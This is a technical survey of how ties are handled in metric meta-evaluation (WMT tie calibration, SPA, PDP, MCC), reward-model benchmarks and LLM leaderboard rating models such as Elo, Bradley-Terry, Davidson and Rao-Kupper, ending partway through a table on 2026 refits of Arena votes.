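The best threshold also depends on how often people rate translations as tied. Suppose stricter annotators had found one more error in each successive translation, leaving no ties. The raw scores would then get all ten pairs right, and a threshold of 0.05 would get only eight. Deutsch and colleagues saw this effect with BLEURT-20, another trained model, when they chose its threshold on WMT21 data and applied it to WMT22, and vice versa. On English–German, accuracy changed by about 2%. On Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer, probably because people tied 23% of the pairs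 in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

Researchers therefore usually choose the threshold on the same human scores that they use for the test. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as fair because every evaluator gets its best threshold. However, in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) found that WMT23's procedure favoured evaluators with continuous scores, and advise against choosing the threshold on the test set.

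The five translations show how such a bias can arise. Rounding the scores to one decimal place gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Without a threshold, the rounded scores get seven pairs right, the same as the original scores. But rounding leaves only three thresholds to try (0, 0.1 and 0.2), and the best of them still gets seven right. The original scores offer more thresholds, one of which gets nine right. Some of that advantage is real, because rounding removes information, but the rest comes from having more chances to fit the test data.

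*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which tests automatic scoring of long answers, uses a less flexible rule, setting the threshold so that the automatic evaluator ties as many pairs as people do. In the example, this gives a threshold of 0.06, with three ties and eight pairs right. The rule still uses human data, but only the overall tie rate, which leaves less room to fit individual pairs. The safest option is to set the threshold on separate data with a similar tie rate.

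### Evaluators that should fail

Perrella and colleagues also tested WMT's procedure with "sentinels", automatic evaluators that lack information needed to judge translations properly. A sound procedure should therefore rank them low. One sentinel is given only the translation, so it can assess whether the text reads well but not whether it is correct. Another is given only the source text, and a third only the reference translation.

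At WMT23, the translation-only sentinel came tenth, ahead of COMET and BLEURT-20. The source-only sentinel ranked fourth on one part of the test, where Perrella and colleagues pooled all Chinese–English translations and measured Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It had learned that some texts are harder to translate than others, which raised its correlation on the pooled translations. When they compared only translations of the same text, it fell to the bottom because it gives them all the same score, while GEMBA-MQM, a version of GEMBA that finds errors with GPT-4, rose from seventh to first. WMT has since adopted this grouping by source text for testing evaluators on individual translations.

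Sentinels also show that some calibrated scores mean little. On the English–German data from WMT24, the source-only sentinel, which ties all translations of the same source, had a calibrated accuracy of 0.429. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation and was long the field's standard measure, did barely better, at 0.431.

### Comparing whole translation systems

Systems rarely tie on average score, but many differences between them are too small to be reliable. Plain pairwise accuracy gives an evaluator the same credit for picking the winner of a near-tie as for picking a clear winner. It can also give several evaluators the same score. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), 21 evaluators got only 11 different scores on WMT22's English–German data, and five shared one score.

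Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted in 2024:

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of 1 − |p_h − p_m|

Here p_h comes from the human scores and p_m from the automatic evaluator's. To calculate either one, the researcher randomly decides, for each text, whether to swap the two systems' scores, then recomputes the difference in means. After 1,000 shuffles, p is the share in which the first system's lead was at least as large as in the original scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence for the first system, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 is no evidence either way.

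| p_h | p_m | Situation | SPA credit | Plain accuracy credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Both clearly favour the first system | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | People are sure, the evaluator is not | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | The evaluator is sure, people are not | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 0.53 | Near-tie for both, with opposite leaders | 0.95 | 0 |

On the same WMT22 data, SPA gave all 21 evaluators different scores, and 163 pairs of them differed significantly, compared with 108 under plain accuracy. But SPA cannot distinguish tied systems from unresolved ones, because p_h can be near 0.5 for both.

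### WMT25: good on systems, poor on single translations

WMT25 used SPA for systems and calibrated accuracy for individual translations, and the two gave very different rankings. Among the language pairs with reference translations, Lavie and colleagues report these results:

| Evaluator | Rank on systems | SPA | Rank on translations | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0.849 | 18 | 0.489 |
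| Claude 4 | 2 | 0.833 | 31 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 4 | 0.789 | 2 | 0.554 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 16 | 0.572 | 17 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge of systems, but on individual translations it scored slightly below a sentinel metric that doesn't use the source text. The chrF metric, a 2015 formula that counts shared character sequences, came second. The organisers found this surprising and mention longer, harder texts and a wider range of languages as possible reasons.

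Coarse scores are another plausible cause, although the organisers did not test this. If a language model gives many translations the same round number, averaging over hundreds of texts still separates the systems, but individual translations remain tied. These ties were also less likely to be correct than in earlier years. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair, had a calibrated accuracy of 0.193, which suggests that the human annotators, most of whom set their scores on a slider, tied only about a fifth of the pairs.

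Human raters show the same pattern. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used one set of human scores as the reference and entered other sets as automatic evaluators. The human entries consistently ranked much lower on calibrated accuracy than on SPA. For English–German in 2023, one set of slider ratings was in the second group on SPA but ranked 14th on calibrated accuracy. Proietti and colleagues suspect that the bias towards continuous scores explains the lower rankings, since people also give discrete scores. They add that some of the human annotations may have been poor.

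### Counting the size of each difference

Calibrated accuracy treats all ordered pairs alike, so confusing a perfect translation with one that has a single minor error costs as much as confusing it with nonsense. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) instead. It is the Pearson correlation between human and automatic score differences, taken over all pairs of translations that share a source text. Each pair enters in both directions, so the average difference is zero and the formula reduces to:

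PDP = Σ Δh Δm / √(Σ Δh² × Σ Δm²)

Δh is the difference between the two human scores, and Δm is the difference between the automatic ones.

Suppose people score three translations 0, −1 and −10. One automatic evaluator scores them −1, 0 and −10, and another scores them 0, −10 and −1. Each reverses one of the three pairs, so both have an accuracy of 67%, and no tie threshold would raise it. But the first evaluator has a PDP of 0.98 because it reverses two translations that people scored almost equally, while the second has a PDP of −0.34 because it reverses two that people scored 9 points apart.

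PDP needs no tie threshold. When people tie a pair, Δh is 0 and the pair adds nothing to the numerator, while any difference the evaluator reports adds to the denominator. A small invented difference therefore lowers PDP only slightly. However, the evaluator gets no direct credit for a correct tie, so PDP does not measure whether the evaluator recognises equal translations. Dilanni and Deutsch set PDP to 0 for an evaluator that ties every pair.

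On WMT24's English–German data, the translation-only sentinel ranked 6th of 26 on calibrated accuracy and 16th on PDP. On WMT23's English–German data, two further rounds of human annotation ranked 5th and 8th on calibrated accuracy but 1st and 2nd on PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch also built artificial evaluators that each detected one category of error perfectly and missed all others. These evaluators' PDP scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the average severity of the errors in each category and 0.40 with the number of errors. For calibrated accuracy, the correlations were 0.30 with severity and 0.66 with number.

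This is a strong case for reporting PDP when serious errors matter most, but a weaker one for dropping calibrated accuracy, which depends on the assumption that human annotators should rank first and sentinels low. PDP is also sensitive to extreme scores. A pair that differs by 25 points, the usual penalty for a text that isn't a translation at all, adds as much to Σ Δh² as 625 pairs that differ by one point. Dilanni and Deutsch suggest capping such scores.

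### Asking directly whether a translation is error-free

Three quarters of the English–German ties at WMT22 were between translations without errors. Deutsch and colleagues suggested handling these ties first, with a threshold for perfect translations, and then calibrating on the remaining pairs. A new task at WMT26 (2026) tests the first step by itself. Automatic evaluators must classify each translation as error-free or not, without seeing a reference translation. A translation counts as error-free if human annotators marked no errors in it and gave it a score of at least 85 out of 100.

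Teams that enter WMT26's score-prediction task also take part in a new task by default, and they have to submit their own threshold along with their scores. This prevents the threshold from being tuned on the test data. Some evaluators don't need to tune a threshold. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that looks for individual errors and labels a translation error-free if none remain after it merges its findings.

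The task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient because one answer is probably much more common than the other:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect "error-free" labels, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and incorrect "contains errors" labels. Suppose 20 of 100 translations are error-free. A baseline that labels every translation "contains errors" has an accuracy of 80%, but its MCC is 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0. An evaluator that correctly labels 12 of the 20 "error-free" and wrongly gives 8 others the same label has an accuracy of 84%, only 4 percentage points above the baseline, but an MCC of 0.5.

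The organisers warn that the cut-off of 85 suits their annotation instructions and may not suit other scores. The task also doesn't cover ties between translations with equally serious errors.

### Judges that can declare a tie

Language models that compare two answers can often declare a tie. Whether they should depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests judges on answers that carry citations or other signs of evidence. In some pairs, the answers differ only in these decorations, so a tie is correct. In others, the plain answer is moderately better, so a tie is a mistake. Suppose a new instruction to ignore citations raises the tie rate from 50% to 90% on equal pairs and from 5% to 40% on unequal ones. The overall tie rate would make the judge look less biased, but the judge would also have become worse at recognizing the better answer. Measuring the tie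 rate separately for each kind of pair shows both changes.

Agreement between judges also needs two figures, one that counts ties and one that excludes them. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, three language models judged pairs of systems. Any two of them agreed in 66–76% of cases when ties counted as a verdict. Agreement rose to 82–91% after the researchers removed every case in which either judge had declared a tie, so reporting only the higher figure would hide most of the disagreement.

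### Reward models and questions with several right answers

Reward models score answers so that developers can train language models to produce better ones. Most tests of reward models use questions with one good answer and one or more bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also includes 102 questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model that scores "red" much higher than "green" could make a language model's answers less varied for no reason.

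The benchmark combines two tests: whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. It doesn't require correct answers to have equal scores, which a model with continuous output would almost never give.

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap to the wrong answer | Spread of correct answers |
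|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fussy | 9.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In this made-up example, both models pass the first test, but only Even passes the second. Comparing two gaps from the same model requires no tie threshold, and multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the results.

The ties questions make up about 5% of the benchmark but a sixth of the final score, which is the unweighted average of six categories. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on ties, compared with 90.6 for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a later study of reward models, left out the ties questions because they did not fit its setup. Excluding them from the published scores moves LMUnit-llama3.1-70b from third to fifth and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth to third.

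## Turning votes with ties into Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Unlike a test of reward models, a leaderboard built from votes has no answer key, because its ranking comes from fitting ratings to the votes. Rating systems treat wins and losses in much the same way but count ties differently, and the choice of method can change which model comes first.

Suppose three models each play 100 games against one common opponent, where a game is one vote between two answers.

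| Model | Wins (W) | Losses (L) | Ties (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| Y | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| Z | 58 | 22 | 20 |

Each of the three models comes first under at least one common rule.

| Rule | What sets the order | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | W / L | 2.21 | 3.00 | 2.64 | Y |
| Half-win rule | W + T/2 | 67 | 65 | 68 | Z |
| Davidson, one shared tie parameter | W + T/2 | 67 | 65 | 68 | Z |
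| Rao-Kupper | (W + T) / (L + T) | 1.89 | 1.55 | 1.86 | X |

With only 100 games each, these differences could easily be due to chance. The standard error of Z's 68 points is about 4 points. More votes would not make the rules agree, because if the shares of wins, losses and ties stayed the same, each rule would eventually give its own winner a statistically clear lead.

### The Elo update

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess in the late 1950s. After each game, both players' ratings change according to this formula:

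new rating = old rating + K(S − E), with E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

S is the player's score in the game, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score, d is the player's rating lead over the opponent, and K sets the size of the rating update.

A model rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,000. With K = 32, a tie lowers its rating by 32 × (0.76 − 0.5), or about 8.3 points, and raises the other model's by the same amount. A tie moves unequal ratings toward each other, because the higher-rated model's expected score is above 0.5, and leaves equal ratings unchanged.

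The order of the games also matters. If models A and B both start at 1,000, A ends on 1,016 if they tie and then A wins, but on about 1,014.5 if A wins and then they tie.

### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this dependence on order by fitting all the votes at once. Each model i has a strength π_i, and the model has no ties:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

On the Elo scale, a model's rating is 400 log₁₀ π_i plus a constant, which gives the same curve as E. The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In the example, set the common opponent's strength to 1. The log-likelihood for a model with strength π is then:

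W log(π / (π + 1)) + L log(1 / (π + 1))

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to log π is W − (W + L)π/(π + 1), which is the actual number of wins minus the expected number. The slope is zero when π = W/L.

For a single vote, the slope of the Bradley-Terry likelihood is S − E, so an Elo update is one step up that slope using only the latest vote (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019, *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*). Arena has used both Elo updates and a Bradley-Terry fit to all votes. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that Elo can follow changes in the data, but its ratings never converge, unlike those from the fit to all votes.

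### Dropping ties or counting half-wins

Since the Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, the evaluator has to remove them or convert them into wins and losses.

Removing ties leaves π = W/L, so Y comes first with 45/15 = 3.00. This measures how often voters choose a model when they choose at all. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, from another live arena, also excludes ties, but does so when computing win rates between pairs of models. Excluding ties is reasonable if a tie means the voter did not really compare the answers. If voters found the answers equal, however, it discards evidence that the models are close. For example, a model with two wins, no losses and 98 ties would get an infinite rating.

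The half-win rule counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. The score equation, which sets the slope to zero, then becomes:

W + T/2 = n × π / (π + 1)

Here n is the number of games, including ties. The right-hand side rises with π, so when every model plays 100 games against the same opponent, the model with the most points gets the highest rating. Z comes first with 68 points, and the model with 98 ties is rated only about 7 Elo above its opponent.

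The rule also affects the error bars. A formula for plain wins and losses gives Y's 65 points a standard error of 4.8. The correct value is 3.6, because Y's 40 ties all have the same score and so vary less than wins and losses would. Resampling the original votes avoids this mistake.

### Elo's hidden model of draws

Elo updates use a score of ½ for a tie but never give the probability of one. Szczecinski and Djebbi worked out which probabilities would justify the update. Let F be the expected score E from the Elo formula. Since F + (1 − F) = 1, squaring both sides gives:

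F² + (1 − F)² + 2F(1 − F) = 1

Now let F² be the probability of a win, (1 − F)² the probability of a loss, and 2F(1 − F) the probability of a tie. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the difference in log strength is:

- 2(1 − F) after a win
- 2(½ − F) after a tie
- 2(0 − F) after a loss

All three equal 2(S − F). The factor of 2 only changes the step size, so absorbing it into K gives the Elo update. The same argument applies to fitting all the votes at once, so the half-win Bradley-Terry fit has the same hidden model.

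When two players are equal, F is ½, so the model predicts a tie half the time and a win for each side a quarter of the time. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) compares each game to two hidden contests without ties. A player who wins both contests wins the game, and if each player wins one, the game is tied.

E is therefore the expected score, not the probability of winning. A model with a 200-point lead has an implied 58% chance of a win, 37% chance of a tie and 6% chance of a loss. Its expected score is 0.76 because each tie adds half a point.

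In many settings, draws are much less common than Elo's hidden model implies. About a quarter of English Premier League football matches over ten seasons were draws, and Szczecinski and Djebbi found that the model's predictions were particularly poor there. Keeping the same ratings and correcting the draw rate only for predictions worked almost as well as refitting the ratings with a better draw rate. The hidden draw rate therefore matters less for ranking models than for predicting how often they will win.

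### Davidson's tie parameter

In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a model with an adjustable tie rate:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

When ν is 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Two equal models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 2 gives one half. At that value, the probability of a win can be rewritten as:

P(i beats j) = (√π_i / (√π_i + √π_j))²

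This is F² again, with √π in place of π. So Elo's hidden model is Davidson's model with ν fixed at 2 and a rating scale half as wide.

An evaluator can estimate ν from the votes instead. The tie probability equals ν√(P(win) × P(loss)), so apart from ν, each tie enters the likelihood as half a win and half a loss. With the common opponent's strength at 1, the score equation for each model is:

W + T/2 = n × (π + ½ν√π) / (π + 1 + ν√π)

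The right-hand side is the model's expected number of points. It increases with π for any value of ν, so a shared ν ranks the models by points, with Z first.

The best fit to the example has ν ≈ 0.68, so equally strong models tie about 25% of the time. Szczecinski and Djebbi give a quick estimate, ν ≈ 2p/(1 − p), where p is the overall share of ties. This estimate assumes that wins and losses are about equally common. Here p is 70/300, which gives ν ≈ 0.61. That is too low because the three models are all stronger than their opponent, and ties are less likely in uneven games.

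They also added a tie parameter to the Elo update by replacing E with Davidson's expected score. In their football tests, they favoured a value of 1, partly because a lower value makes a tie between equal teams less likely than a win for either side. That restriction need not apply to votes on AI answers, because two models can be equally good overall and still rarely give equally good answers to the same prompt.

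### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that voters notice only differences above a threshold. The perceived difference between two answers is the difference in log strength plus random noise that follows a logistic distribution. A voter calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than η. With θ = e^η, the probabilities are:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j)

P(j beats i) = π_j / (θπ_i + π_j)

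P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(i beats j) × P(j beats i)

When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and ties disappear. The last formula multiplies the two probabilities where Davidson's takes the square root of their product. Each tie therefore enters the likelihood as a full win and a full loss. Setting the slope to zero gives:

(W + T) / (L + T) = π(π + θ) / (1 + θπ)

The right-hand side increases with π for any θ, so ranking by π gives the same order as ranking by (W + T)/(L + T). X comes first with 72/38 = 1.89, followed by Z with 78/42 = 1.86 and Y with 85/55 = 1.55.

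X wins because a tie counts as stronger evidence of closeness than it does under the half-win rule. X has the fewest ties, so ties pull its rating toward the opponent's the least. The best fit has θ ≈ 1.72, a threshold of about 95 Elo points.

### TrueSkill's draw margin

TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel developed at Microsoft in 2006 for matching players in online games, also uses a threshold. Each player has an estimated skill and an uncertainty about that estimate. Performance in a single game varies around the player's skill with a standard deviation of β, following a normal distribution. A game is tied if the two performances differ by no more than the draw margin, ε. If the skills of players i and j are s_i and s_j, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

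P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j − ε) / (√2 β))

P(tie between equals) = 2Φ(ε / (√2 β)) − 1

An operator usually chooses the tie rate and calculates ε from it. With β at its usual value of 25/6, a 10% tie rate between equally skilled players gives an ε of about 0.74. A tie moves the two skill estimates toward each other, as in Elo, and moves the more uncertain one further. A tie between players with equal estimates leaves both estimates unchanged but reduces their uncertainty.

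This rule differs from Rao and Kupper's only in the shape of the noise, but that difference changes the winner here. Fitting the draw-margin model to the example by maximum likelihood, without TrueSkill's starting assumptions about skill, puts Z first. In units of √2 β, Z is rated 0.50 above the common opponent, X 0.49 above and Y 0.38 above. With normal noise, a tie has the effect of only about 0.7 wins and 0.7 losses at these ratings.

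### How much a tie counts

A simple way to check how much the choice matters is to credit each side with c wins for every tie and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Against one common opponent, the strengths are:

π = (W + cT) / (L + cT)

| Value of c | First |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Y |
| 0.14 to 0.81 | Z |
| Above 0.81 | X |

Setting c = 0 drops ties, c = ½ counts each as half a win, and c = 1 gives the Rao-Kupper order. Z leads over the widest range of c, and a small change in how ties are counted would not change the leader. Evalica's *Bradley-Terry*, the documentation for a rating function in an open library, lists a tie weight with a default of 0.5. An evaluator could rerun a leaderboard with weights of 0 and 1 to see whether the leader changes.

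The shortcuts in this example work because every model plays the same number of games against the same opponent. In general, the score equation must sum the expected results over all of a model's opponents. Suppose another model scores 60 points from 100 games against an opponent rated 100 Elo points higher than the common one. Under the half-win rule, it is about 170 Elo points ahead of the common opponent, while Z, which scored 68 points, is 131 ahead.

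In a full tournament where every pair plays equally often, the half-win rule and Davidson's model rank players by points. Edwards reproduces Davidson's proof of this property, which he calls consistency, and notes that Rao and Kupper's model does not always have it. Dropping ties can unbalance such a tournament. If a player ties often with the strongest opponents, most of its remaining games are against weaker ones, and the fit has to correct for that.

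### An objection to Davidson's model

Edwards revives a criticism by the statistician Herbert David. When the data contain only two players, Davidson's estimate of their strength ratio is wins divided by losses, however often they tied. Edwards compares two records, each with a score of 48 to 24.

| Wins | Losses | Ties | Fitted ν | Strength ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 32 | 2 | 4 |

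In Edwards' view, many ties suggest that two players are close, so they should not be irrelevant to the estimated gap.

The example shows a problem with the scale more than with the ranking. At ν = 2, Davidson's strengths are the squares of the half-win strengths, so a ratio of 4 corresponds to a half-win ratio of 2. Both fits predict that the stronger player will get two thirds of the points. The danger is in comparing rating gaps from leaderboards with different tie rates. Even with the same votes, the gaps depend on the model:

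| Lead over the common opponent, in Elo points | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 138 | 191 | 168 |
| Half-win rule | 123 | 108 | 131 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.68 | 165 | 144 | 176 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 1.72 | 148 | 102 | 144 |

Z leads by 131 rating points under the half-win rule and by 176 in Davidson's model, but both fits predict that Z will score 68 points in 100 games.

Edwards first tries a model in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected scores. This fixes the two-player case, but with three or more players it can rank a player above someone who scored more points, even in a balanced tournament. He therefore recommends estimating the strengths first, without letting the tie parameter affect them, and then holding them fixed while estimating how often players tie. The result agrees with Mark Glickman's simpler approach from 1999, which counts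 a tie as half a win. An evaluator who publishes half-win ratings can follow the same two steps to get realistic tie probabilities without changing the ranking.

### Different tie rates for different pairs

A single tie parameter implies that any two pairs of chatbots with the same rating gap tie equally often. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that this did not hold in Arena's votes. The standard Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% when fitted to ties. One plausible reason is that ties depend on more than how close two chatbots are overall. For example, two chatbots may fail on the same hard prompts, or give almost identical answers because they had similar training.

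Ameli and colleagues therefore let the tie parameter differ between pairs. Estimating every pair separately would risk overfitting, since 150 models form 11,175 pairs. They instead build the parameter from contributions by the two models:

η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

The vector g holds values estimated from the votes, and φ holds values fixed in advance. With k values per model, 150 models need 150 × k tie parameters, so the choice of k balances fit against complexity. Setting k to 0 restores the single shared parameter. In Davidson's model, ν_ij = e^(η_ij), and in Rao and Kupper's, η_ij is the threshold.

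They add the models' contributions instead of multiplying them, because with multiplication a low value for one model could suppress the tie rate for all its pairs. Their version reduced the errors in fitting ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

A better fit can also change what the ratings measure. If each of the three pairs in the example has its own tie parameter, both models match all the wins, losses and ties exactly.

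| Model with a separate tie parameter per pair | Strength formula | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | W / L | 2.21 | 3.00 | 2.64 | Y |
| Rao-Kupper | √(W(W + T) / (L(L + T))) | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.21 | Z |

Davidson's model now gives the same strengths as dropping ties, because the extra parameters account for all the ties and only wins and losses determine strength. Rao and Kupper's model moves Z ahead of X. On a large leaderboard, the effect should be weaker because the factored version has far fewer parameters than there are pairs, and each AI system meets many opponents. But a statistical model that predicts ties more accurately does not necessarily give a more appropriate ranking. The evaluator has to decide separately whether a tie should count as evidence that two AI systems are equally strong.

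### What Arena does with "tie" and "both bad"

Arena's early Elo code scored both "tie" and "both bad" votes as 0.5, according to an excerpt quoted in *Human level representation?*, a Hugging Face discussion thread. Arena kept this rule when it moved to Bradley-Terry ratings. Ameli and colleagues describe its 2024 method as adding half of each pair's ties to each model's wins against the other.

Arena still uses Bradley-Terry ratings, according to its *FAQ*, which does not explain how ties count. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published under the site's former name, LMArena, describes a public file of 140,000 conversations in which each vote is either a win for one of the models or one of two kinds of tie, "tie" and "both bad."

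The code is also public. LMArena announced the Arena-Rank package and said that it powers all its leaderboards. The example in the announcement loads the same file and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with no tie parameter, to the recorded outcomes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists changes to vote filtering, weighting and confidence intervals, but none to the scoring of ties.

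The half-win rule therefore very probably still applies to both buttons, although these pages do not give the current value of a "both bad" vote. Anyone can check by running the package on invented data, such as 60 wins for the first model, 20 for the second and 20 "both bad" votes. A lead of about 147 Elo points for the first model means the package counts "both bad" as a half-win. A lead of 191 means it drops those votes, and 70 means it counts them as losses for the first model.

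Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same votes in a research database, instead records a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both bad" vote as 0. That makes sense for counting how often a model gave a satisfactory answer. But fitting Bradley-Terry ratings directly to those numbers would count each "both bad" vote as a win for one of the two models the voter had rejected.

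Under the half-win rule, "both bad" votes pull two models' ratings together even when the prompt was just too hard for both. The Hugging Face thread includes a proposal to count each of these votes as a loss for both models against an imaginary perfect AI. This would record the shared failure, but an opponent that never loses has no finite Bradley-Terry rating. So the evaluator would also need votes that count as wins against it, for example by asking voters separately whether each answer is acceptable.

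In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from "Battles in Direct", an experiment that turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. Users can skip the vote, and Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner, so these votes contain no ties. Some people probably skip because they see no difference, which has the same effect as dropping a tie. Arena's ratings may therefore treat ties in two ways, counting them as half-wins in ordinary battles and dropping them in "Battles in Direct". How much this matters depends on why people skip, which cannot be determined from the votes alone.

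SciArena, a platform where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, duplicates votes instead of splitting them. The effect depends on which votes are duplicated. Entering every vote twice, with each tie becoming one win for each side, gives X 134 wins and 66 losses, a ratio of 2.03, the same as under the half-win rule. Duplicating only the ties gives X 72 wins and 38 losses, and the order matches Rao and Kupper's, with X first.

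Duplicating every vote also makes the data look twice as large. The standard error of X's 67 points would come out as 3.3 points instead of the correct 4.4. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating confidence intervals from resamples of the original votes and duplicating the votes only after resampling.

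## How much tie rules have changed real leaderboards

In the constructed example, the tie rule decided the winner because the tie rates of models X, Y and Z ranged from 10% to 40%. Tie rates vary much less between models on real leaderboards. When researchers have applied several tie rules to the same votes, the top of the ranking has hardly changed, but the predicted odds between particular models have shifted.

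### Four rules on the same votes

Ameli and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they fitted 30 statistical models to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Four of the models are the standard rules from the previous section. The table gives each rule's root-mean-square error, in votes per pair of chatbots, with more weight on pairs that were compared often. The last column gives the error across all outcomes in the tenth of the data they held out.

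| Tie rule | Wins | Losses | Ties | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 29.7 | 29.7 | – | 27.4 |
| Ties dropped | 35.1 | 35.1 | – | 30.0 |
| Rao-Kupper | 48.2 | 69.9 | 103.5 | 52.8 |
| Davidson | 51.0 | 71.8 | 109.8 | 54.3 |

Only Rao-Kupper and Davidson can be compared fairly, and Rao-Kupper does slightly better in every column. Half-wins have the lowest errors, but that doesn't make them the best rule, because the first two fits predict only wins and losses, which is easier than predicting three outcomes. Those two fits also have different targets, since one counts half of each tie as a win and the other ignores ties.

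The appendix also qualifies the large improvement that Ameli and colleagues got from letting tie rates differ between pairs. With 20 tie parameters per chatbot, Rao-Kupper's error on ties fell from 103.5 votes to 16.8 on the data used for fitting, but only from 67.4 to 66.4 on held-out data, a clear sign of overfitting. With ten parameters per chatbot, the held-out error was much lower, at 32.1.

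Ameli and colleagues charted the ranks from 12 of their fits, including all four standard rules, and the leading chatbots kept stable positions. Lower-ranked chatbots moved more. Kendall's tau between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, which means they disagreed on at most about 165 of the 8,256 pairs that 129 chatbots form.

Including covariance changed the rankings more than the choice of tie rule did. A fit with covariance estimates a separate spread for each pair and divides the pair's score gap by it, so the same gap can mean better odds against one opponent than against another. When Ameli and colleagues grouped the 30 rankings by similarity, the first split separated fits with covariance from those without it. All four standard tie rules were in the group without it.

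The tie rule mattered so little partly because the chatbots had similar tie rates. The PyPI page for *leaderbot*, the software that Ameli and colleagues released, lists results for the top 20 chatbots, each of which tied in between 20% and 25% of its votes. Suppose two chatbots each score 120 points from 200 votes against the same opponent, one with 40 ties and the other with 50. Counting each tie as half a win rates them equally. Dropping ties puts the second ahead by about 6 Elo points, and counting each tie as a full win and a full loss puts the first ahead by about 2. A difference in tie rates of this size can therefore reorder only chatbots already within a few Elo points of each other.

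### Where the other ties went

Ties make up 20.4% of the votes in that dataset, but Ameli and colleagues say in their slides that over a third of Arena's data are ties. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examine a fuller version of the same log, with 1,799,991 votes. They find that ties make up 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots and 44% of votes between versions of the same chatbot.

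The likely reason is the "both bad" button. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts plain ties and "both bad" votes separately, at 18.7% and 17.0% of all votes, or 35.7% together. Without the "both bad" votes, plain ties are 18.7 out of the remaining 83.0, or 22.5%, which is close to the 20.4% in the paper by Ameli and colleagues. They do not describe removing these votes, but doing so is common practice. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, excludes "both bad" votes and counts the remaining ties as half-wins.

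If this explanation is right, the stable ranks are evidence only about plain ties. Including "both bad" votes would nearly double the number of votes the tie rule affects, and chatbots may differ more in how often they fail than in how often they match an opponent.

### Refits from 2026

No 2026 refit of public votes seems to isolate the tie rule's effect on the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues come closest, because they change the tie rule while keeping the votes and the rest of the analysis fixed, but they do this to study head-to-head odds between related chatbots. They find that votes between related chatbots are more one-sided than the chatbots' overall ratings imply, and they measure this with a multiplier on the log-odds. A multiplier of 1 means that related chatbots behave like unrelated ones.

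| Treatment of ties | Versions of one chatbot | Sizes in one generation | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
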